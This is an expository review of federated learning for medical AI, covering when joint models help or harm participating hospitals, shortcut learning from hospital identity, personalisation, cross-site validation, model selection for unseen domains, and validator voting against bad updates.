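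Their results fit this explanation but don't establish it. If the benefit comes from equal weighting, a developer with pooled data could get it by giving each facility equal weight. Suppose ten of the 30 clinics had 500 patients each and the other 20 had 50 each. Ordinary pooled training would give every patient equal weight, so by the earlier formula the clinics would provide only as much variety as 14 equally weighted ones. Comparing the averaged model with a pooled model that gives every clinic equal weight would test whether averaging adds anything beyond equal weighting.

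How far the result extends to other clinics is also uncertain. Trottet and colleagues calculated statistical significance from five training runs on overlapping data. This accounts for differences between runs but not between facilities, so the models might rank differently at another 18 facilities.

The table sorts these findings by comparison. It leaves out EXAM, for which a single percentage isn't enough to fill the columns.

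| Study | Own patients, compared with local-only | Outside patients, compared with local-only | Compared with pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pati and colleagues, brain tumours | Not measured | Compared only with an ensemble of four local models; no significant difference | Not measured |
| Sarma and colleagues, prostate | No clear gain | Gain | Not measured |
| Ren and colleagues, surgery | Mostly little change | Not measured | Similar AUC, lower AUPRC in Jacksonville |
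| Trottet and colleagues, clinics | Gain | Gain | Equal for participants, better for outsiders |

### Good averages and local failures

A model can work well at most hospitals and still fail at some. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition that grew out of the brain tumour federation. In its largest part, the organisers sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents, which tested them on 2,625 patients. The models were trained on pooled data (1,251 cases from 23 sites), not by federated learning. Their failures at some institutions show that even pooled data from many hospitals may not be enough for a model to work everywhere, but they aren't evidence against federated learning.

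The top-ranked model's median Dice score was above 0.9 at most institutions, while human experts agree with one another at about 0.83 on average. But scores were noticeably lower at several institutions, mainly for the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. Some of the failures occurred even at hospitals that had contributed training data. The best models scored about the same at any given institution, and scores varied much more between institutions than between these models.

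When Zenk and colleagues inspected scans on which models scored poorly, they found that models sometimes mistook signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour or missed small tumours separate from the main one. Some of the experts' outlines were also wrong. The organisers could inspect 1,201 test cases, and they excluded the 125 with major labelling errors from the final analysis. They also confirmed by eye that models had failed on some of the remaining scans.

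In a separate part of the challenge, seven teams used simulated federated learning to find better ways of choosing participants and combining their updates. The winning team trained with only the six largest participants in each round, and the runner-up alternated between using all participants and leaving out the slow ones. Zenk and colleagues conclude that choosing participants selectively can speed up training without reducing accuracy. The ranking only compares federated methods, so it doesn't measure what any hospital gained by joining.

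Averages can hide failures like those at the 32 institutions. If a site has 20 of 1,000 test patients and its score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the overall average falls by only 0.008. Pati and colleagues averaged over all patients, so large sites dominate their main results. One site in their federation, with 46 cases, had supplied faulty outlines, and the researchers noticed only after training, when they looked for sites with low scores. The faulty data didn't visibly lower the overall average, but nobody knows how much better the model would have been without them.

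An average score can also hide a worse result at one hospital. The joint prostate model scored 0.895 overall, much higher than any local model, but SUNY's own model did better on SUNY's patients. A hospital needs results for its own patients before it adopts a joint model, which is one reason for participants to test the model as well as train it.

### Reasons to expect smaller gains in practice

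The test data sometimes influenced the choice of model. Pati and colleagues used the participants' held-back cases to choose among the models from different rounds, so the scores on those cases are probably slightly too high. They also compared ten candidates on some of the data from outside sites. The two types of candidate differed by less than 3%, so choosing between them can't explain the whole improvement, but a completely untouched test set would give a more reliable figure.

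The brain tumour sites also prepared their data in ways that probably made the data more similar across sites. They all aligned their scans with the same software, and their experts could start from automatic outlines and correct them. The models that drew those outlines were trained on public data, as was the starting model. Experts at many sites may have left some of the same errors uncorrected, in which case agreement with their labels would overstate accuracy. A hospital that joins without this preparation may have more trouble than the results suggest.

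All these studies were retrospective, using scans or records from care that had already taken place. They measured whether a model's output matched an expert's outline, a recorded outcome or a diagnosis from software, not whether doctors who use the model make better decisions. Retrospective studies can also leave out awkward cases. Pati and colleagues excluded patients who were missing any of the four required types of scan, although hospitals will meet such patients. The Florida study is more realistic in one way, because testing on later operations includes changes in patients and treatment over time. Trottet and colleagues plan to run their model silently during real consultations, which would test it on new patients without affecting their care.

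Publication bias probably exaggerates the gains too, though these studies can't show by how much. Members of a federation have less reason to write a paper if it never gets started or if its model is no better than local ones. Setting one up takes a lot of work, so a failure may end the project. Commercial interests may add to this. Employees of NVIDIA, whose software the hospitals used, co-wrote the prostate study, and employees of Intel, whose hardware ran the server, co-wrote the brain tumour study.

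The researchers did publish some disappointing results, including no improvement from adding 30 sites to the brain tumour federation and no clear gain for prostate patients at their own hospitals. But these appear in papers about projects that succeeded overall. The 33% improvement in outlining the tumour core is relative to a model trained on 185 public cases. For a cancer centre with several hundred cases of its own, the improvement over a model trained only on those cases could be much smaller.

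## When does another participant make the model worse?

The joint prostate model beat all three hospitals' models on outside scans but did worse on SUNY's patients than SUNY's own model, a result researchers call negative transfer. *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measures negative transfer as a participant's local-only accuracy minus its federated accuracy, with the same amount of computation for both. The sampling model used earlier predicts when a joint model will harm a participant but help an outsider.

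### The joining threshold

In that model, each party's data scatter around its own mean. A party with $n$ points that works alone has an expected squared error of $S/n$ on its own mean. If $K$ such parties build a joint model, joining lowers this error only if

$$T\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{S}{Kn} < \frac{S}{n}$$

Subtracting $S/(Kn)$ from both sides and dividing by $1 - 1/K$ gives $T < S/n$, or $n < S/T$, so the number of participants cancels out. With $S = 100$ and $T = 1$, joining a group of any size helps if each party has fewer than 100 points and hurts if each has more.

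Suppose five parties have 500 points each. Joining the other four raises a party's error on its own mean from 0.2 to 0.84, because its own average was already precise, and the other parties' data pull the model away from it. But the error on a newcomer's mean falls from 2.2 to 1.24. The newcomer is no more likely to resemble one party than another, so the average of all five is a better estimate for it than any single party's average.

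This threshold applies when the parties disagree about the right answer. If they differ only in their inputs, like the writers in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, even a party with a lot of data may gain from training with the others.

### Who would choose to join?

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, derive the same threshold and ask which groups would form if each party cared only about its own expected error. Parties of equal size would all join one group if they were below the threshold and all stay alone if above it.

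The result is less obvious when the parties have unequal amounts of data. In one of their examples, $S = 10$ and $T = 1$, so the threshold is 10 points. Parties A and B have 5 points each and C has 25, and the joint model weights each party by how much data it has, as FedAvg does.

| Grouping | A's error | B's error | C's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| A with B, C alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
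| B with C, A alone | 2.00 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

C would gain slightly from training with a single small partner, which has too little weight to change the model much. But A and B do best with each other, because C's data would dominate any model they shared with it. The only stable grouping is therefore one where A and B train together and C trains alone.

This is a poor outcome for a newcomer, whose error by the same formulas would be 2.5 with A and B's model, 2.4 with C's and 1.84 with a model from all three. Donahue and Kleinberg's follow-up, *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021), studies how far stable groupings fall short of the best possible ones, but it also counts only the parties' own errors. A consortium that wants its model to work at other hospitals may need to give its largest members some other reason to stay.

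### Personalised models

One such reason is that a participant doesn't have to use the joint model unchanged. It can fine-tune the model on its own data, keep some layers private, as the self-driving fleets did in FedCKA, or mix the joint model with its local one. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the best mix always has a lower expected error than staying alone. When all parties have $n$ points, the best weight for a party's own model works out as

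$$w = \frac{nT}{nT + S}$$

The table shows how this changes the earlier example, with five parties, $S = 100$ and $T = 1$. Each cell gives the error on the party's own mean, then on a newcomer's mean.

| Points per party | Local-only | Joint | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 / 4.00 | 1.20 / 1.60 | 0.93 / 1.87 |
| 100 | 1.00 / 3.00 | 1.00 / 1.40 | 0.60 / 1.80 |
| 500 | 0.20 / 2.20 | 0.84 / 1.24 | 0.17 / 1.91 |

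Even a party with 500 points now gains slightly from joining. However, the mixed model is always worse than the joint one for a newcomer. A federation that personalises its models should therefore also keep the joint model and give it to outsiders.

Fine-tuning has the same effect here as mixing the joint and local models, because each training step moves the parameter from the joint value towards the party's own. If each step covers 10% of the remaining distance, 17 steps give almost exactly the best mix for 500 points, which is five sixths local. After 50 steps, the joint model has almost no influence on the result.

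The guarantee assumes that a party knows the right weight. The party would have to estimate it from validation data, and a small hospital has little to spare. Donahue and Kleinberg also consider giving every other party's model a separate weight. With the best weights, an additional party can't raise anyone's expected error, because the others can always set the weight of its model to zero. In their example, three parties have 30 data points each, one has 300, and $S$ is again 10. A small party's expected error is 0.333 when it trains alone, 0.280 when it mixes its model with the joint one, and 0.269 when it uses separate weights.

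Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, tested local fine-tuning of models that predict death in hospital, using two simulated federations, one of 12 care units in a Boston hospital and one of 49 hospitals across the United States. One pass of local training raised the AUC by 0.010 to 0.024 for six of seven federated methods in the care units, but by at most 0.002 for any method across the hospitals. The care units differed much more than the hospitals did, with death rates from 0.3% to 20.3%, and one unit held 79% of the records. Some of the gain in the care units may come only from fine-tuned models learning their unit's death rate, which can raise the AUC because it compares patients across units, but doesn't improve the ranking of patients within a unit.

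Personalisation can help nearly every participant when the task is the same everywhere. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), personalised federated models beat local-only ones at 24 of 25 blood donation centres when predicting iron deficiency from routine blood counts. Centres with weaker local models tended to gain more, with a correlation of -0.74. Chance would produce some of that pattern, because a centre whose local model did badly through bad luck will probably look better on any second attempt.

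### How a hospital becomes a clue to the disease

The sampling model predicts that more participants help outsiders, but *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a second hospital's data can lower accuracy even when the test includes that hospital's own patients.

In one study, researchers used four public chest X-ray collections, MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest, with between 100,000 and 243,000 images each. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or "no finding", they trained one model on hospital A's images and another on images from both A and B. They tested both models on new images from both hospitals and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups (diseased and healthy patients at each hospital). Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations of label, first hospital and second hospital,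 or 43%. When the researchers cut the combined data to the size of the first hospital's, the share rose to 51%.

Compton and colleagues blame a spurious correlation between hospital and disease. Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 images, of which 400 at A and 100 at B come from diseased patients.

1. In the combined data, an image from A is four times as likely to show disease as an image from B. Neither collection contains this pattern by itself.
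2. The network can tell where an image comes from. A network trained for this purpose could distinguish MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of the image.
3. Using the hospital as a clue lowers the training loss. With a cut-off of 50%, a network that knows the disease rates calls an image from A diseased if its appearance is more than 1.5 times as likely in a diseased patient as in a healthy one. For an image from B, the appearance must be more than 9 times as likely.
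4. A model trained only on A would have used 1.5 for B's images too, if they looked similar. The new model misses B's diseased patients whose signs fall between 1.5 and 9.

Using the clue would raise accuracy for diseased patients at A and healthy patients at B, and lower it for the other two groups. In 37 of the 47 harmed cases, accuracy rose for the first set of patients and fell for the second, which is consistent with the model using the clue. Learning more about the disease itself shouldn't lower accuracy for either set. For most of the diseases, worst-group accuracy also fell further when the added hospital had a lower disease rate relative to the first, as in the example.

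These patterns are better evidence than the 43% figure. Random variation between training runs would lower accuracy in about half the cases even if the second hospital made no difference. The figure therefore shows that even data from one of the test hospitals often fails to help, but not that adding a hospital is harmful on average.

The effect also depended on the disease. Adding a second hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so other clues are more useful to the network. The median worst-group accuracy was only 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for cardiomegaly, so most of these models did very badly on at least one group whether or not they used the clue.

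Using a different cut-off at each hospital might repair part of the damage. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) treats the shortcut as a calibration problem, with the model overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, and proposes calibrating the groups as if the disease were equally common in each. In the example, this would mean dividing the model's odds of disease by 2/3 at A and by 1/9 at B, so that the same signs would lead to the same prediction at both. But as long as the disease rates stay the same, the clue makes predictions more accurate on average, so removing it lowers average accuracy somewhat while improving results in the worst group.

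### Why balancing helps only sometimes

One remedy is to make the disease equally common in both collections before training. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower disease rate. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 harmed cases, but training on the balanced pair beat training on the first hospital's data alone in only 33 of those.

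Balancing the rate of pneumonia between two hospitals' datasets can make the model worse, partly because it discards data. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of MIMIC's images and 1.3% of NIH's, so matching the rates means throwing away about 80% of NIH's images. Balancing made the model worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped. Across all cases, balanced pairs did worse than a single hospital 27% of the time, which fell to 16% when dataset size was held equal.

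Another reason is that knowing the hospital can help a model interpret an image even when disease rates are equal. A haze over the lungs, for instance, might come from disease or from one hospital's scanner, so knowing which scanner took the image helps to interpret the haze. Relying on signs of the hospital can therefore still improve the model's predictions, but the model can misread those signs.

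Participants in a federation could balance their data without discarding any of it by giving more weight to their rarer cases during local training. Generating artificial cases is riskier. Tertulino and colleagues had each participant generate artificial patients who resembled its real deaths, and this lowered the AUC of all seven methods in both federations, while weighting the real cases avoided the loss. In the care units, AUC fell by an average of 0.051, and artificial patients made up as much as 99.7% of a unit's positive training cases. The researchers think the artificial patients reproduced the peculiarities of a few real deaths and that aggregation then spread these to every participant.

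### Can a hospital tell in advance which data will help?

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, looked for a way to tell in advance which additions of data would help. Their models predicted deaths among intensive care patients at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 patients from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. Adding one hospital's data to another's raised the AUC by as much as 0.08 for one pair of hospitals and lowered it by 0.01 for another.

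The score for the distance between two hospitals comes from a simple classifier trained to predict which of the two a patient comes from. It is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the candidate hospital for that hospital's own patients. The score is about 0.5 if the hospitals' records look alike and close to 1 if the classifier can easily tell them apart.

Across all pairs of hospitals, the score had a correlation of -0.30 with the change in AUC from replacing the test hospital's own model with one trained at the other hospital. This is statistically significant, but the score accounts for only about 9% of the variation. It also describes the effect of swapping one hospital's data for another's, while a hospital wants to know the effect of adding the other's data to its own. The two effects had a correlation of 0.47. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates predicted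 the change in AUC even less well, and none correlated significantly with it.

The score did identify useful partners in the researchers' main examples. At hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three nearest hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding the three farthest lowered it to 0.826, and a mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. (The text says "worst three" for both 0.855 and 0.826, but 0.855 must be the result for the best three.) These differences are small for a test on 400 patients, perhaps 20 to 40 of whom died.

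Results for patient subgroups were inconsistent. Adding the three nearest hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served subgroup from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443, but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199, even though the overall AUC there rose. Shen and colleagues think small samples are the likely reason, so these figures are weak evidence of which subgroups would gain or lose elsewhere. They do show that a hospital can't assume adding other hospitals is safe for every subgroup just because overall performance improved.

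The score would probably be less useful for X-rays. Compton and colleagues' networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, so nearly every pair of hospitals would score close to 1 and the score couldn't rank them. The score also measures only how different the patients' records look, while the joining threshold depends on whether the same signs lead to the same outcome.

### Does federated training cause the same harm?

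Both of these studies pooled their data. Federated training could in principle learn the same shortcut, because FedAvg with one local step per round makes essentially the same updates as pooled training. With more local steps, each hospital's model trains longer on that hospital's disease rate before the server averages the models, and it's hard to predict what the averaged model will retain.

Two recent studies compare federated and local-only models on much the same X-ray collections, treating each collection as one participant. *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis using general-purpose self-supervised representations* (Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues, 2025) trains models to recognise pneumonia and normal scans. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues, 2026) adapts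 a pretrained medical model and tests it on five other findings. The table gives the average AUC on each participant's own test images, first for its local-only model and then for the federated one.

| Participant | Lotfinia and colleagues | Poudel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Children's X-rays, Vietnam | 0.767 / 0.774 | Not included |
| VinDr, Vietnam | 0.912 / 0.937 | 0.831 / 0.847 |
| NIH, United States | 0.692 / 0.715 | 0.771 / 0.771 |
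| PadChest, Spain | 0.853 / 0.849 | 0.887 / 0.859 |
| CheXpert, United States | 0.810 / 0.793 | 0.636 / 0.732 |

Lotfinia and colleagues' results seem to fit the joining threshold. The two largest participants lost performance while the smaller ones gained, though only CheXpert's loss was statistically significant. But CheXpert was also the largest participant in Poudel and colleagues' study, where it gained the most. Its local model there was very weak, so the quality of a participant's own model seems to matter more than the number of its images.

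PadChest did slightly worse with federated training in both studies. In the second, a model trained on pooled data scored 0.888 on PadChest's images, about the same as PadChest's own model. This suggests that averaging caused the drop, rather than the other participants' data, although the pooled model followed a different training schedule and each result comes from a single run.

CheXpert's loss in the first study was entirely on pneumonia, where its AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.716. Pneumonia was also one of the labels for which Compton and colleagues found most harm, but this isn't good evidence of the same shortcut. If a model only raises or lowers its estimates for everyone at a hospital, the ranking of those patients doesn't change, so the hospital's AUC stays the same. Detecting the shortcut would require worst-group accuracy for diseased and healthy patients at each hospital, which neither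 study reports. There is fairly good evidence that federated training can harm a large participant, but none yet on whether it does so through this shortcut.

Lotfinia and colleagues reduced the harm by starting from a network pretrained without labels on ordinary photographs. CheXpert's federated AUC rose to 0.803, no longer significantly below its local model's. But the local models didn't have this pretraining, so some of the improvement may come from it rather than from better collaboration between participants.

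*Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that models trained on pooled data can be fairer to demographic groups, on average, than models that parties train alone, but that federated models might not keep this benefit. Parties whose own models were most biased got fairer models by joining. This pattern suggests that a party whose own model is already fair has less to gain and may pick up bias from the others.

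### When the same label means different things

Some of the apparent difference between hospitals' patients may come from how the hospitals label scans. If one hospital records "possible pneumonia" as diseased and another records it as healthy, a model that looks only at the scan can't match both hospitals' labels.

A model that recognises the hospital can match both sets of labels. Here the clue that Compton and colleagues warn about would raise measured accuracy, though the patients are the same and only the records differ. Personalised models would also raise measured accuracy, because they can fit a hospital's labelling habits very well, including its mistakes. A good score on a participant's own labels therefore doesn't prove that personalisation has made the model better at finding disease.

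Poudel and colleagues used four collections with different lists of findings, so they compared models on the five findings that all four shared. They also counted CheXpert's uncertain labels as positive. The model trained on CheXpert scored 0.636 on CheXpert's own test images, lower than the 0.694 scored by the model trained on NIH. They think the most likely reason is CheXpert's uncertain labels and known problems with label quality.

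Unreliable labels do more damage when they come from the largest participant. CheXpert had about half the training images, so FedAvg's usual weights would give it about half the influence. Merging the four separately trained models once gave an average AUC of 0.743 with those weights and 0.781 with equal weights.

A server can look for signs of such differences without access to the participants' data. Rubak and colleagues suggest monitoring each participant's losses, its validation accuracy, and the size and consistency of its updates. Unusual values would show that a participant differs, but not why. To investigate the cause, the participants could label a shared set of images, as the dentists in that study did.

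### Choosing and grouping participants

If some participants harm each other, a server can group similar ones and train one model per group. In the earlier example of hospitals A, B and C, whose best parameter values are 0, 1 and 4, an equally weighted joint model had squared errors of 2.78, 0.44 and 5.44. If A and B share a model and C trains alone, the errors fall to 0.25, 0.25 and 0. This works if C's patients really are different. If C's best value is 4 only because it has few patients, training alone deprives C of the help it needs from the other hospitals' data.

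Patients can also be grouped across hospitals. Tertulino and colleagues report that Li Huang and colleagues (2019) grouped similar patients from 50 hospitals and trained a model for each group, and that these models predicted deaths and length of stay better than FedAvg did.

A cruder approach is to leave out the participants that don't fit. Tertulino and colleagues tested a method that groups participants by the direction of their updates and averages only the largest group. It ranked last of seven methods in the care units, with an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.874 for FedAvg and 0.886 for SCAFFOLD. Across the 49 hospitals, which were more alike, it did about as well as FedAvg. Discarding the updates from units with unusual patients lost useful information. After one pass of local fine-tuning, the same method reached 0.891 in the care units, slightly ahead of SCAFFOLD at 0.889, so personalisation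 can make up for a poor choice of participants.

Participants can also decide for themselves when to collaborate. In *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026), each centre estimates how much every possible partner would improve its model, and trains alone in any round where it expects collaboration to do harm. The method matched the best federated alternative while sending 9% as much data as FedAvg. When the centres were set to seek diverse partners, 41% of them did not collaborate in a typical round. However, the 230 "centres" were care units in particular years from a single database, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for independent hospitals.

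A participant may also gain nothing from taking part because the server's rule for combining updates gives it no influence. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) tested models on a medical centre's own patients after training with and without that centre. On a collection of skin images, a centre lost up to 42 percentage points of accuracy by leaving. But when the server took the weighted median of the updates, five of the six centres lost at most 0.7 points. The remaining centre had more than half the total weight, so the median was always its value, whatever the others sent.

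Most of these methods aim to improve results for the participants, which favours partners who resemble each other. Training a model for outsiders may require choosing participants who differ. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, choosing participants with dissimilar updates worked better across all parties than choosing similar ones. *FedDiverse* (2025) applies this idea to spurious correlations, selecting participants for diversity to train one model that works for all of them. A model can more easily unlearn a misleading pattern that holds at one hospital if another hospital's data contradict it, so the participant with the lowest similarity score may contribute the most useful data.

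## What is gained when participants also validate the model?

Developers can use participants' test results to measure how well a finished model works, choose among candidate models, or decide which updates the server accepts during training. One set of results can't serve all three purposes well, because once developers have used a test to choose or change a model, the model's score on that test is no longer an independent measurement.

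### Testing every model at every site

The most informative way to evaluate a federation's models is to test each participant's local model and the joint model on every participant's held-out data. With $K$ participants this gives $K(K+1)$ results, which is 6 for two participants and 420 for twenty.

*FedMann* (Sommers, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for two American health systems, the national Veterans Affairs (VA) system and Boston Medical Center. Its models predicted which patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would not get the recommended first treatment. The VA had 4,887 patients, 96% of them men, and Boston had 261, 59% of them men. Each site kept 40% of its patients for testing. The table gives AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

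| Model | Boston patients | VA patients |
|---|---|---|
| Boston's own | 0.70 (0.56–0.81) | 0.64 (0.61–0.67) |
| VA's own | 0.68 (0.54–0.80) | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) |
| Federated | 0.68 (0.55–0.80) | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) |

Studies most often leave out the results for the other site's model, which are the most useful ones here. They suggest that Boston could have used the VA's model, since the federated model did no better. This isn't surprising, because FedAvg gave Boston only about 5% of the weight. The VA gained almost nothing from Boston. The VA's own model was trained without Boston patients, so its score in Boston measures performance at an outside hospital. In a larger federation, measuring the joint model's performance at outside hospitals would require training a version without each site in turn.

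The Boston results are very imprecise, however. The test set had 105 patients, and the published error rates imply that only 25 of them missed the recommended treatment. After the first round, the federated model's AUC in Boston was 0.014 lower than that of Boston's own model, with a confidence interval from 0.123 lower to 0.099 higher. The federated model could therefore be much worse or much better for Boston's patients, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the two models are equally good for them.

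Testing at each site can also reveal problems that the AUC doesn't measure, such as poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. In Boston, the hospital's own model gave probabilities that were too low and too close together, and the federated model was much better calibrated. But the average squared error of the probabilities was 0.171 for both models, and estimates of calibration from 25 cases are unreliable.

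Cross-site testing can be quick for small models. Two people ran all three rounds of FedMann in about 30 minutes, not counting data preparation, by exchanging files through a shared repository. Larger groups can use an open-source platform such as MedPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons. MedPerf sends packaged models to hospitals, which run them on their own patients' data and return only the scores. The organisers of the FeTS brain tumour challenge used it for their tests.

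Such testing is still uncommon. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found external validation in only 40 of 213 studies (18.8%). Most of those 40 tested on another public dataset, sometimes a different edition of the one used for training, and few tested on patients from independent hospitals. The reviewers could not extract from any of the 213 studies how much performance fell with noisier images, lower resolution or a change of domain.

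Studies with external validation had an average Dice score of 0.905, compared with 0.887 for studies without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two groups also used different models and data, and many of the external datasets may have closely resembled the training data, so models may still perform worse at new hospitals.

### Choosing a model for an unseen domain

Before training, engineers must choose settings such as the step size, and afterwards they must choose which round's model to keep. They want the version that works best in the new domain, but they have no data from it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced the DomainBed benchmark suite, describes three ways of choosing.

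- **Training-domain validation** holds back some examples from every training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a model without each domain in turn, tests it on the absent domain and averages the results. The best settings are then used to train a final model on all domains. This assumes that the new domain comes from the same population of domains.
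- **Test-domain validation** picks the model that does best on data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid benchmark, because anyone who has labelled data from the new domain could simply train on them.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C are choosing between two settings for a model. On held-back scans from all three, the first setting scores 95% and the second 92%. When each hospital is left out of training in turn, the first averages 70% on the hospital left out and the second 78%. The first model may have learned to use marks that identify the three hospitals' scanners. With training-domain validation, the hospitals would still choose the first setting, because the held-back scans contain the same marks.

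Leave-one-domain-out validation takes more computation than training-domain validation. With three hospitals, trying 20 settings requires 20 training runs with training-domain validation but 61 with leave-one-domain-out validation, because each setting is tried three times and the final model is then trained on all the hospitals. With 50 hospitals it would take 1,001 runs, unless the hospitals were left out in groups. With only three hospitals, each trial model is trained on two, so the settings that suit it may not suit a model trained on all three.

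Bai and colleagues used a less demanding alternative in their benchmark. They kept one or more domains out of training permanently and used them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In most cases this gave a better model than validating on the training domains. It made no difference on the handwriting data, where the unseen writers were hardly different from the participating ones. Bai and colleagues suggest considering training-domain validation instead when there are only two or three training domains. They don't explain why, but performance on a single held-out domain may be a poor predictor of performance on a new one.

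Other studies find that accuracy on the training domains can be misleading. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that model versions with high validation accuracy often did poorly on the test domain, and suggests that spurious correlations in the validation data are a major reason. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites earlier work in which selecting by average accuracy gave much worse models than selecting by worst-group accuracy. However, measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which a federation may not have. The 2023 paper uses training-domain validation to avoid leaking test data, but calls the choice of selection method an open problem.

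### How much do published gains depend on the choice?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare methods under the same conditions. They tried 20 randomly chosen combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. Ordinary training on pooled data beat the best earlier results they found on four common benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.0 points. In the published version, which compared 14 methods, none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

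The comparison with earlier papers doesn't isolate the effect of model selection, because DomainBed also used a larger network than most previous work and altered the training images in more ways. The comparison among the 14 methods is better evidence, and it suggests that much of the progress reported earlier came from differences in networks, tuning and selection rather than from the methods' special techniques.

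Selecting the setting with the best test score can create an apparent gain. Suppose 20 settings all give models with a true accuracy of 80% in the new domain, and a researcher tests each model on 1,000 images. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score 82.4% on average. Models tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but even half of this 2.4-point gain would exceed many published improvements.

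DomainBed avoids this by choosing settings on one part of a domain's data and reporting the score on another part. Test-domain validation is still unfair, because it selects settings that suit the new domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used it for comparison, they therefore allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the test domain and did not allow early stopping.

Sommers and colleagues similarly used FedMann's test data both to evaluate the model and to decide when to stop training. This probably had little effect, because the federated model's AUC in Boston stayed between 0.68 and 0.69 in all three rounds. Over hundreds of rounds, such a rule could make the model look considerably better than it is.

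A federation that wants to choose a model for non-participants and also measure how well it works for them must keep at least two participants out of training, one for each purpose. In a consortium of three hospitals, that would leave one to train on. A hospital can replace a used test set with data from new patients, which avoids reusing the same examples, but the hospital is still no longer an unseen domain.

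### Voting on updates

Participants can also test the model during training and stop the server from accepting a bad update. In BaFFLe, a defence against backdoors that Andreina, Marson and colleagues introduced in 2020, the server sends each new joint model to a random selection of participants. Each participant uses its own data to compare the model's errors in each class with those of recently accepted models, and votes against the update if the change looks unusual. If enough of them vote against it, the server discards the update and keeps the previous model.

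The validators see only the combined model, so the server can still use cryptography that hides individual updates. But a validator with no pictures of green cars can detect a backdoor for green cars only if planting it also changed the model's errors on other pictures.

Voting works well when a bad update hurts everyone. Suppose there are ten validators, each of whom objects to a sound update by mistake with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and the server rejects an update if six object. It then rejects a sound update only 0.6% of the time:

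$$\sum_{j=6}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,0.2^{\,j}\,0.8^{\,10-j} \approx 0.006$$

Now suppose an update harms one domain, such as scans from one make of scanner, and only two of the validators have data from it. Both always object, but the server still needs four objections from the other eight to reject the update, and those eight object only by mistake. The server therefore accepts the harmful update 94.4% of the time, despite the two validators' correct objections.

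Lowering the number of objections needed to reject an update helps, but it also causes more false alarms. An alternative is a worst-domain rule. For example, if the ten validators come from five domains, two from each, the server could reject an update when both validators from any one domain object.

| Server rejects the update if | Sound update rejected | Update harming one domain rejected |
|---|---|---|
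| 6 of 10 object | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 5 of 10 object | 3.3% | 20.3% |
| 4 of 10 object | 12.1% | 49.7% |
| 3 of 10 object | 32.2% | 83.2% |
| Both validators from any one domain object | 18.5% | 100% |

The 100% figure holds only if the affected validators always object. If each objects with probability 0.8, the worst-domain rule still protects a minority far better, rejecting the harmful update 69% of the time, compared with about 4% for the six-vote rule.

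### What a worst-domain rule costs

With five domains, rejecting 18.5% of sound updates makes training take about 23% more rounds. This may be acceptable, but the share of sound updates rejected rises with the number of domains. With 50 domains and two validators in each, the server would reject 87% of them. Requiring four validators in a domain to object would reduce this to about 8%, but would take 200 validators. The server would also reject a harmful update only if all four validators in an affected domain noticed the harm.

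A strict worst-domain rule can also stop training too early. In the earlier example, the best parameter values for hospitals A, B and C were 0, 1 and 4. If training starts at 5, moving down to 4 helps all three hospitals, but any further move harms C, so C's validators block it. If training starts at −1, it stops at 0, because going higher harms A. The starting point therefore determines which hospital gets its best value. The server could tolerate a small loss in any one domain, but somebody must decide how large a loss is acceptable.

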